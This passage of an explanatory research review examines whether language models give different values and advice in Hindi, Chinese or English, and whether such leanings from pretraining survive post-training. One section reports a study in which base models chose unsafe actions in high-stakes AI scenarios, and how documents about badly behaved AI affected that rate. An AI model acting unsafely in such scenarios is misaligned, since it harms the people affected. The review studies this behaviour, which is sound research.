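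The three models also differed from one another. The table shows their average positions in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations.

| Model | Deference to caution | Warmth to rigour | Depth to brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.14 towards deference | 0.17 towards warmth | 0.14 towards brevity |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.09 towards deference | 0.10 towards rigour | 0.08 towards brevity |
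| Opus 4.7 | 0.24 towards caution | about 0.07 towards rigour | 0.23 towards depth |

The 0.07 is a calculation based on the three models' positions on an axis, which should cancel out because each model supplied a third of the sample. This figure conflicts with Anthropic's description of Opus 4.7 as the model that leans most towards rigour. On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leaned towards candour and Opus 4.6 towards execution.

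These differences are small. The widest gap in the table is 0.38 standard deviations, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on deference and caution. If positions follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, versus 50% if the models were identical. With 5,000 conversations in each group, the study can detect differences of a few hundredths of a standard deviation, which no individual user would notice. A statistically detectable difference between languages may therefore not matter in practice.

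The labelling is another weakness, because a Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, judged the replies of Claude models. If it labels the ordinary courtesies of Hindi as warmth, some of the difference between languages comes from the labels. The Decoder reports that Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out a remaining bias. Such a test could miss the problem, because a translated conversation may lack the courtesies that a native speaker would have used.

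The main limitation for the claim about data exhaustion is what the study's axes measure. None of them compares obedience with independence or religious with secular values. Deference here means accommodating the user, not respecting elders. If the young woman writes that she wants to work in film, a more deferential reply might encourage her to ignore her parents. Claude's warmth in Hindi is therefore not evidence that it has absorbed traditional Indian values.

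Anthropic does not know which properties of its training data cause the differences, or how much of the variation is desirable. It suggests that some languages have too little data for training to produce consistent values, and that the available text may over-represent certain kinds of writing, such as professional documents.

### The same question in another language

Experiments come closer to the young woman's case because the researcher can ask the same question in different languages. The effects they find are mostly small and not always in the same direction.

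*Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) found the clearest contrast between languages. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT a set of tests from cultural psychology in English and Chinese, then repeated them with Baidu's ERNIE. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and judged whether a person's behaviour came from personality or circumstances. Their answers put more weight on the group and on context in Chinese, and more on the individual and on formal logic in English.

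The difference extended to practical advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes a test in which GPT helped an insurance company choose between two slogans. GPT leaned towards the one about "your family's future" when prompted in Chinese and the one about "your future" when prompted in English. Bilingual people can show a similar effect. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* cites research in which Chinese-English bilinguals held more positive attitudes towards mental health issues when they read about them in English.

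Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute the finding. They point out that Lu and colleagues used only 4 to 12 items per task and two models. Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 new items for each of four experiments and gave them to eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Prompt language had no significant overall effect in any experiment. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study, declined to publish their reply because it did not challenge the conclusions strongly enough.

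Sun and Wang's results are more consistent with a language effect than they acknowledge. They tested eight models in four experiments, and seven of the 32 comparisons showed a significant difference between languages. Chance alone would produce one or two at the usual 5% threshold. GPT was sensitive to language in two experiments, while Claude, Gemini and Grok were not in any. In one experiment, they told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, which could easily hide an effect of language. Sun and Wang had to write their own items because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs, so the two teams may have measured partly different things.

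*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, a 2026 study that tested an American and a Chinese model in English and Chinese, supports a modest version of the original claim. When explaining someone's behaviour, the models gave individual causes an average score of 4.68 in Chinese and 4.74 in English, and collective causes 3.05 in Chinese and 2.93 in English. These differences match those between people in the two countries but amount to only 0.23 and 0.34 standard deviations. An experiment with 30 items would miss effects of that size more often than not. The models also mentioned more objects when they described a scene in English, which contradicts the cultural explanation because research on people predicts more background detail in Chinese.

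In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2025) paid human translators to put 15 questions that people might actually ask into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. She then asked each question three times in every language, including English. When a parent wrote that a son had come out as gay and that they did not "believe in that", ChatGPT recommended openness and support in every language. All three chatbots she tested also gave much the same answers across languages about domestic violence and equal education for girls. But DeepSeek tried harder to talk a user out of attending a protest when the question was in Chinese.

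Open questions produced more variety, but it was hard to interpret. When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English. But DeepSeek consistently put tolerance first in Chinese, so the difference in ChatGPT's answers may not reflect a cultural difference.

Piper also noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned in English in the chat window and then answered in the user's language. If newer models often do this, their answers would tend to be similar across languages, and any shift in values strong enough to change the English reasoning would affect answers in every language. But the observation covers only a few conversations, and a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect how it reaches an answer.

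### When the user names her country

An April 2026 audit, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, separated the effect of language from the effect of naming the user's country. It gave three models ten dilemmas, including a conflict between a career and parents' wishes. The models answered in English and in local languages, with and without a line such as "I am from India". Two other AI models scored the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist).

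The second column of the table compares answers in the local language with answers in English when the user named her country in both. The last two columns show, in standard deviations, how far each signal alone moved the answers from those given in English with no country named. Negative numbers mean a move towards collectivism.

| Model | Local language compared with English, country named in both | Local language alone | Country alone |
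|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.144 points | −0.39 | −0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.139 points | −0.75 | −1.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.094 points (not significant) | −0.32 | −0.61 |

When the user stated a country, writing in the local language instead of English made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and did not significantly change GPT-5.4's. When the user stated no country (third column), the local language moved all three models towards collectivism, Gemini most of all. Gemini apparently treats both the language and the country as signs of a more collectivist user, and reacts most strongly when someone names a foreign country in English.

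The third column is the relevant one for most users, since someone who writes in Hindi seldom adds that she is from India. It is also less reliable, because its baseline is only ten plain English answers per model. The second column is based on more answers, but its effects are small and the two judges agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575). With a standard correction for testing three models, Gemini's result would no longer be significant and Claude's would be borderline.

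The language effects are also small compared with the models' overall lean. Claude's advice averaged 0.89 points more individualist than the survey answers from users' countries, a gap about six times the size of its language effect. Comparing scored advice with rescaled survey averages is a rough method, but switching to Hindi clearly does not make Claude's advice match the answers of a typical Indian respondent.

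Naming a different country in the prompt also affects image generators more than changing the prompt's language. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) reports that switching prompts from English to Chinese barely changed the values in the images, while switching the country from the United States to China changed them more.

### Does better Hindi bring Indian values?

More Hindi text should make a model better at Hindi, but it may not bring the model's answers closer to the values of Hindi speakers. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) examined the link between language ability and cultural alignment in Danish, Dutch, Portuguese and English.

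The researchers asked models to imagine surveying ten people on a topic and to write down the replies. They named no country, so the language was the only clue to who the people were. GPT-3.5 then marked each reply as for or against, and the researchers correlated the share in favour on each topic with the share in the World and European Values Surveys. If 70% of Danes support something and seven of ten imagined replies in Danish do too, the model matches Denmark on that topic.

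Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills also matched the local population better. In the published version, Rystrøm and colleagues report no consistent relationship for OpenAI's models or the open OLMo family. In the preprint, how consistently a model answered predicted cultural fit better than how well it handled the language.

The models are now old, and the languages tested make it hard to tell which country's values a model reflects. Most of the countries' survey profiles correlate with one another at 0.7 to 0.95, so a model could give rather American answers in Danish and still appear to fit Denmark well. Hindi or Arabic would give a sharper contrast. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat rising scores on Hindi benchmarks as a sign that a model's values are becoming more Indian.

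### Three explanations with different forecasts

A model could answer differently in Hindi and in English because the training text differs, because manners differ, or because post-training was uneven. The expected effect of adding Hindi text depends on which of these is the cause.

The claim about data exhaustion relies on the first explanation, that models learn values from what people write in each language. The political evidence from Waight and colleagues and the small differences between Chinese and English prompts fit this explanation well, but Claude's profile fits it poorly. On the audit's survey scale, Russia scores 2.73 for individualism, which is closer to India's 2.08 than to the United States' 3.52. If Claude's style followed the values of each language's speakers, its style in Russian should be closer to its style in Hindi than in English, yet Claude was most rigorous in English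 and Russian. Warmth is not the same as collectivism, so this is stronger evidence against the explanation when it is applied to Claude's style than when it is applied to Claude's advice.

Politeness is a simpler explanation for Claude's warmth. Hindi speakers choose between three words for "you" according to respect and intimacy, and a blunt correction that seems normal in one language can seem rude in another. A model that has learned these conventions may sound warmer in Hindi while giving the same advice. Piper's results fit this explanation, because the substance of the answers seldom changed. Grammar alone cannot explain the warmth, since Russian also has a formal "you".

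Third, post-training may work less well in languages with less data. Developers train models to be accurate and to warn of risks, and Claude leaned most towards both rigour and caution in English. Russian has far more text than Arabic or Hindi in the FineWeb2 collection, which matches their order on the warmth axis. Piper also found that chatbots sometimes declined borderline requests in English and French but answered them in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese. Chinese fits this explanation poorly because it has plenty of web text. But a developer may still have fewer example answers in Chinese than in French, so the amount of web text may not reliably indicate how much post-training a language receives.

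| Explanation | Hindi answers after more Hindi text | English answers |
|---|---|---|
| Values from text, tied to Hindi | Advice moves towards the posts' values | Little change |
| Values from text, in shared concepts | Advice moves towards the posts' values | Advice moves in the same direction |
| Politeness conventions | Tone changes, advice stays the same | No change |
| Weaker post-training in Hindi | Tone and advice become more like those in English | No change |

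The last row contradicts the claim about data exhaustion. If extra text improves a model's Hindi, whatever it learned from English example answers may carry over to Hindi more fully. More foreign text would then make the model's answers more alike across languages. Under the politeness explanation, Hindi social media posts could make a model's Hindi replies less warm, because social media is often blunter than the writing already in a training collection.

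Several of these effects could occur together and partly cancel out. Suppose the posts raised the share of Hindi answers that favour obedience by ten percentage points, while better transfer from English lowered it by eight. A researcher would see a rise of two points and might conclude that the posts carried no particular values. On present evidence, politeness and uneven post-training explain Claude's differences in style better than cultural values do, while learned values better explain the differences in its political answers. Either explanation could apply to career advice.

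A comparison of small models with and without the added Hindi posts could also separate these explanations, if researchers asked for career advice in both Hindi and English and scored the recommendation separately from its tone. The share of the change that crosses languages would be:

transfer = change in English answers / change in Hindi answers

If the share of answers favouring obedience rose from 10% to 30% in Hindi and from 10% to 14% in English, the transfer from Hindi to English would be 0.2 (4 points divided by 20). Asking the same questions in Marathi, which uses the same script as Hindi, and in Tamil, which uses a different one, would show whether the change follows the script, the region or neither.

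To have an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point rise in Hindi, the researchers would need about 60 answers from each model, compared with about 1,000 for the four-point rise in English. A team that collected 60 answers in each language would probably find the shift in Hindi, miss the one in English, and wrongly report that nothing had changed for English-speaking users.

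## How much of the effect survives post-training?

Suppose Hindi posts have made a base model more likely to recommend obedience to parents. Before the model advises the young woman in Lucknow, its developer trains it further on example answers, ratings and programming problems. Each of these could remove, preserve or strengthen the tendency. Researchers have observed all three outcomes, though mostly in small models and seldom for cultural values. The outcome seems to depend largely on whether the later training covers the subject at all.

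### Where values enter after pretraining

Post-training usually begins by training the model to predict good replies to a set of prompts, so the model can learn the values of whoever wrote the replies directly from them. The writer is often another model. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) counted the languages in two open collections of these examples. UltraChat was 99.9% English. The collection behind the Tülu models was 86.9% English, although its developers had meant to use only English, and just 71 of its 1.3 million examples were in Bengali.

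In the next stage, preference training, people or a model in their place compare answers to the same prompt. The developer can train a reward model to predict these ratings and then use its scores in reinforcement learning. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. OpenAI disclosed in 2022 that the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. According to Ryan and colleagues, most human-written preference collections since then lack such details. GPT-4 rated the answers for three of the four chat models they studied.

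Written principles such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, can shape both stages. A model can check draft answers against the principles and then rewrite or rate the drafts, so one English document can influence a huge number of training examples. If that document emphasizes the user's right to make her own choices, the advice about film school probably will too.

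In reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, software checks the answers, so people's views about parents don't affect the reward. This training can still change a model's values as a side effect.

### How much culture is in the later data?

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami et al., 2026), a study from the AI company Cohere, measured how often training data touch on culture. It used Cohere's Command A model to tag 5.6 million samples from ten public collections. A sample counted as cultural if it involved knowledge of a culture, its social customs or preferences, or stereotypes about it, or if it mentioned things like local food and holidays. The table shows one collection for each stage of training.

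| Stage | Collection | Cultural share | Cultural share within humanities and arts | Mathematics as a share of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65.0% | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| Example answers | Dolci Instruct | 12.1% | 49.0% | 42.1% |
| Preference data | UltraFeedback | 17.9% | 35.7% | 3.9% |
| Reasoning examples | OpenThoughts | 0.8% | 26.0% | 88.9% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline in the share of cultural samples, but in their figures that share is larger in the preference data than in the example answers. They attribute the decline largely to the growing weight of technical subjects. If Dolci had the same mix of subjects as CulturaX, about 26% of its samples would be cultural, rather than 12%. The subject mix therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the fall from CulturaX's 65%.

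Some of the rest may come from the method, because the team tagged whole web pages in the pretraining data but only the users' prompts in the later collections. A long page has more chances to mention a festival than a one-line request. A prompt such as "Should I obey my parents?" contains no obvious cultural marker, but the reply may contain many cultural assumptions. The tags are also noisy. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the tagger's agreement with human reviewers on cultural content was 0.27 in English and 0.61 in Hindi. The reviewers did not agree much better with one another.

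The study measures data, not how models behave. A scarcity of cultural examples in post-training could help values from pretraining survive, because little would contradict what a model had learned about families. But the scarcity could also let a general style, such as always laying out the options, spread to family questions. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much the later stages overwrite cultural knowledge from pretraining.

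### Models before and after

Ryan and colleagues tested nine open models at different stages of training, all based on Llama 2 or Mistral. They used 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in seven countries had answered, and compared each model's answer probabilities with each country's results. The Llama 2 base model agreed with Nigerians 2.5 percentage points more than with Americans, while Llama 2 Chat agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. Both models agreed more with Americans than with Jordanians or Chinese people, but the gap was larger in the chat model, at 4.5 points rather than 0.3 for Jordan and 3.1 rather than 1.4 for China. Every base model agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, and this was reversed in every finished model. On this evidence, post-training could have cancelled a shift of several points towards Nigerian opinion.

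A second test suggested the opposite. Ryan and colleagues gave 554 questions from Reddit about countries, such as which has the best flag, to the reward model used to train the chat model Starling. The reward model's ranking of countries closely matched Americans' ratings in a 2017 Gallup poll (correlation 0.93). But Starling's own ranking stayed close to that of its base model, Mistral. The team concludes that pretraining determines a model's preferences on subjects that preference training does not cover.

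These models date from 2023, and newer comparisons show no common direction. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), instruction training made Llama more willing to put personal preferences above cultural norms and moved Qwen slightly the same way, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norms. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested how one 70-billion-parameter model answered World Values Survey questions as people from 12 countries, at four stages from the Llama 3.1 base to the finished Tulu 3. According to its subtitle, post-training erases cross-cultural variance. However, this finding is about how the model imitates people, not the advice it gives by default.

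Comparing finished models also can't show which training stage caused a change. For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran the training themselves on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and tested them along the way. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion and immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Training on the example answers quickly changed the smaller Llama's replies about immigration. One set, WildChat, consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. It raised the probability of a neutral reply by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of the run. The other set, Alpaca, has machine-written examples that are mostly supportive in tone. It raised the probability of a supportive reply by 0.15, although its developers had meant only to teach the model to follow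 instructions.

Preference training with two popular datasets changed less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which is too strong for some topics, since one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. But they convincingly attribute the generally small changes to the preferred and rejected answers, which usually differed in style rather than in values. When the team built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53. PPO, which has a stronger penalty for departing from the earlier model, had almost no effect even with these pairs.

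Example answers may dominate in commercial models too. A team at Google DeepMind took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, trained them only on Gemini's example answers, and compared them with the released models. They performed very similarly on safety tests. The team limits the claim to Gemini, and the tests did not cover cultural values.

In one study, whether later training could undo an existing preference depended on the training method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, made eleven versions of a Llama model that sided with Democrats over Republicans between 0% and 99% of the time on questions that divide the parties. Training on more example answers, split about evenly between the parties, brought every version back to balance. DPO on an evenly split set left them close to where they had started. For some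 training sequences that included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own attempts, no mixture of data restored balance.

If these results carry over, a company that includes enough family dilemmas in its example answers could probably overwrite what a model learned from Hindi posts, while one that relies on preference ratings might not. But Liu and colleagues used example answers to create the original preferences, and preferences from trillions of tokens of pretraining could be harder to remove.

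### The case that pretraining persists

The best direct test is of AI behavior rather than cultural values. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, about 1% of the text was added synthetic documents in which AI systems make safe choices in high-stakes situations. They then had each model choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of scenarios.

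The ordinary base model chose the unsafe action 45% of the time, and the one with the added documents 9%. Both then went through the same post-training, with over two million example conversations followed by DPO. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 34% and 9%. A rough measure of persistence is:

surviving share = difference after post-training / difference before = (34 − 9) / (45 − 9) ≈ 0.7

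The earlier test did not include the instruction, so the 0.7 is approximate. Even so, a small amount of pretraining text clearly had an effect that extensive post-training did not remove.

Documents about badly behaved AI did not have the same lasting effect. They raised the base model's rate of unsafe actions from 45% to 51%, but after post-training, the model trained on them chose the unsafe action less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Text that teaches a value the developer opposes might therefore have a weaker lasting effect than text on something the developer ignores, which could easily include career advice to a daughter.

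The 1% share is realistic for foreign social media posts, but the documents were far more focused than posts would be, because the team generated them from many of the test scenarios. The effect still carried over to scenarios with no matching documents. The models were small and trained in English, with no reinforcement learning on code or mathematics.

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether the subject of post-training affects how much of the effect survives. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained on 3,000 synthetic documents encouraging compassion for animals, then trained copies of it on different sets of example answers in English. They scored each copy on how much moral consideration its replies gave to animals.

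| Training after the compassion documents | English questions | Questions in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| General helpfulness examples | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| Coding examples | 65.2% | 48.6% |

The helpfulness examples cut the score by about 41% in English and by the same proportion in other languages, which suggests that English post-training can also change a model's values in Hindi or Arabic. Coding examples did not lower the score. Reinforcement learning lowered it more than example answers did, and even the model given reinforcement learning on code scored only 30% on the full set of questions, compared with about 44% for the starting model. A developer who trains mostly on code therefore can't assume that earlier values will survive. The comparison lacks a Llama model trained without the compassion documents, so nobody can calculate what share of their effect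 remained.

Post-training could also reintroduce pretraining values through the reward model. Developers usually build one from an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that it keeps some of that model's leanings. Ten reward models scored every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about love, family and friendship. The same difference appeared in the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma.

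In the team's own training runs, about 100,000 preference pairs removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but not between either of them and Qwen. These results are for single words and may not apply to career advice. Still, if Hindi posts strengthened a base model's association between a good life and family, a reward model built from it might give higher scores to answers that put family first, even if the human ratings stayed the same.

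### Dilemmas and activation steering

Post-training could also hide values without removing them. A model that has learned to decline personal questions may answer a survey neutrally but still favour one side when it has to recommend something. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) therefore turns the ten items of the Inglehart-Welzel map into 600 dilemmas about family, work and law. Instead of being asked how important religion is, for instance, a model is asked whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones.

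They read the probabilities each model gave to options A and B instead of waiting for a written answer. If a model gave the secular option a probability of 0.6 and the traditional one 0.2, its secular score was 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters showed stronger secular and self-expression values on the dilemmas than on direct questions. The survey answers had therefore understated how Western the models' leanings were.

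The team then changed those leanings with activation steering, the technique Veselovsky and colleagues had used to make Gemma 2's answers more local. They ran each model on a dilemma with the secular option attached, ran it again with the traditional option, and subtracted the second set of internal numbers from the first. The average difference over many dilemmas gave a direction, v. While the model worked on a new dilemma, they added a multiple of it to the internal numbers h at four layers:

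h′ = h + α × v

A larger α pushes the model further towards secular answers, up to a limit, and a negative α pushes it towards traditional ones.

Steering along one axis of the map also moved the models along the other. Dang and colleagues call this entanglement and measure it as the unintended movement divided by the intended movement. The ratio was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen, so moving Qwen one unit towards secular values also moved it about 0.8 units on the self-expression axis. The two axes are also correlated among countries (0.474), and the models may have learned the connection from that correlation.

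If a model's values are entangled, new training text could affect more than the values it discusses. Posts that favour obedience to parents might also shift a model's answers about homosexuality or free speech, and a developer who corrected one of these might change the others. This is a guess, because the evidence comes from steering rather than training. All three models had already gone through post-training, so the experiment can't show where their values came from. Running the same dilemmas on the base versions would be an easy way to find out.

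### Deliberate counterweights

A developer who wants to keep or restore a wider range of values can collect ratings from more places. PRISM, a public dataset from 2024, contains about 8,000 conversations with people from 75 countries. Sahu and colleagues tagged half of the conversations as cultural, compared with 18% of the much larger UltraFeedback. Meta's Community Alignment dataset (2025) is bigger than PRISM, with almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries, including India. Its candidate answers differ in values by design, which addresses the weakness Bhatia and colleagues found in ordinary preference data. If both answers tell the young woman to follow her heart, an Indian rater who disagrees can't show it by choosing between them.

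PRISM's size may limit what it can do, given that Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 pairs to narrow a difference on a single dimension. Pooling the ratings creates another problem. Liu and colleagues found that post-training exaggerates imbalances in the data. When 70% of the training examples took one group's side, more than 70% of the model's answers did too. A dataset from many countries could therefore still produce a model with the majority's values.

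Training on survey answers has a similar drawback. In *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), fine-tuning on the World Values Survey brought models closer to national results but made their answers less diverse. A model that always gives India's most common answer will match many Indians but misrepresent those who answer differently.

Sahu and colleagues tried two cheaper methods on a 3-billion-parameter model. Further training on only the culturally tagged examples raised its score on a test of social norms by just 0.2 percentage points and lowered its mathematics score by 5 points. Training on all the examples, with labels for their cultural content, subject and place, raised the norms score by 8 points and left the mathematics score unchanged. Companies can also train a chosen trait into a model directly. A Google DeepMind team trained Gemini 3 Flash first on documents describing Gemini as having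 certain traits and then on example chats that displayed them, and found that the chats instilled the traits robustly.

### The same values in every language?

Such tools don't settle what the developer should aim for. People who want uniform values can point out that a chatbot advises individuals, and that a national average is a poor guide to what any one user wants. The young woman may be asking because she disagrees with her family. If the model gives her parents' wishes more weight because she writes in Hindi, she gets less support than a student in Ohio would for the same choice. A father asking about his gay son should not get harsher advice in one language than in another.

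The best argument for adaptation is that uniform values come from particular companies, raters and texts, so they aren't neutral, and the evidence on current models suggests a Western lean. People's circumstances also differ. Where parents rely on their children's income in old age, a daughter who defies them can lose her home and leave them without support, so advice that ignores this may serve her badly even by her own standards. Cohere's *The Culture Funnel* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that a model can be fluent in dozens of languages and still miss the norms and expectations of its users.

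Much of this disagreement disappears if the model adapts its advice to the user's circumstances but not to the values it presumes she holds. It can ask whether the young woman lives with her parents and who pays for her studies without assuming that she ought to obey them. The two sides still differ on what to do when she reveals nothing about herself. In that case, her language alone seems a weak reason to change the advice, because it doesn't identify her country or her opinions.

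Supporters of uniformity and supporters of adaptation would both object to an accidental shift from social media text. If the shift appeared only in Hindi, it would violate uniformity and reflect the people who post most rather than Hindi speakers in general. If it spread to English, supporters of adaptation would object to that as well. A company that held either view would have reason to correct the shift in post-training if it tested the model's family advice in Hindi and noticed the change.
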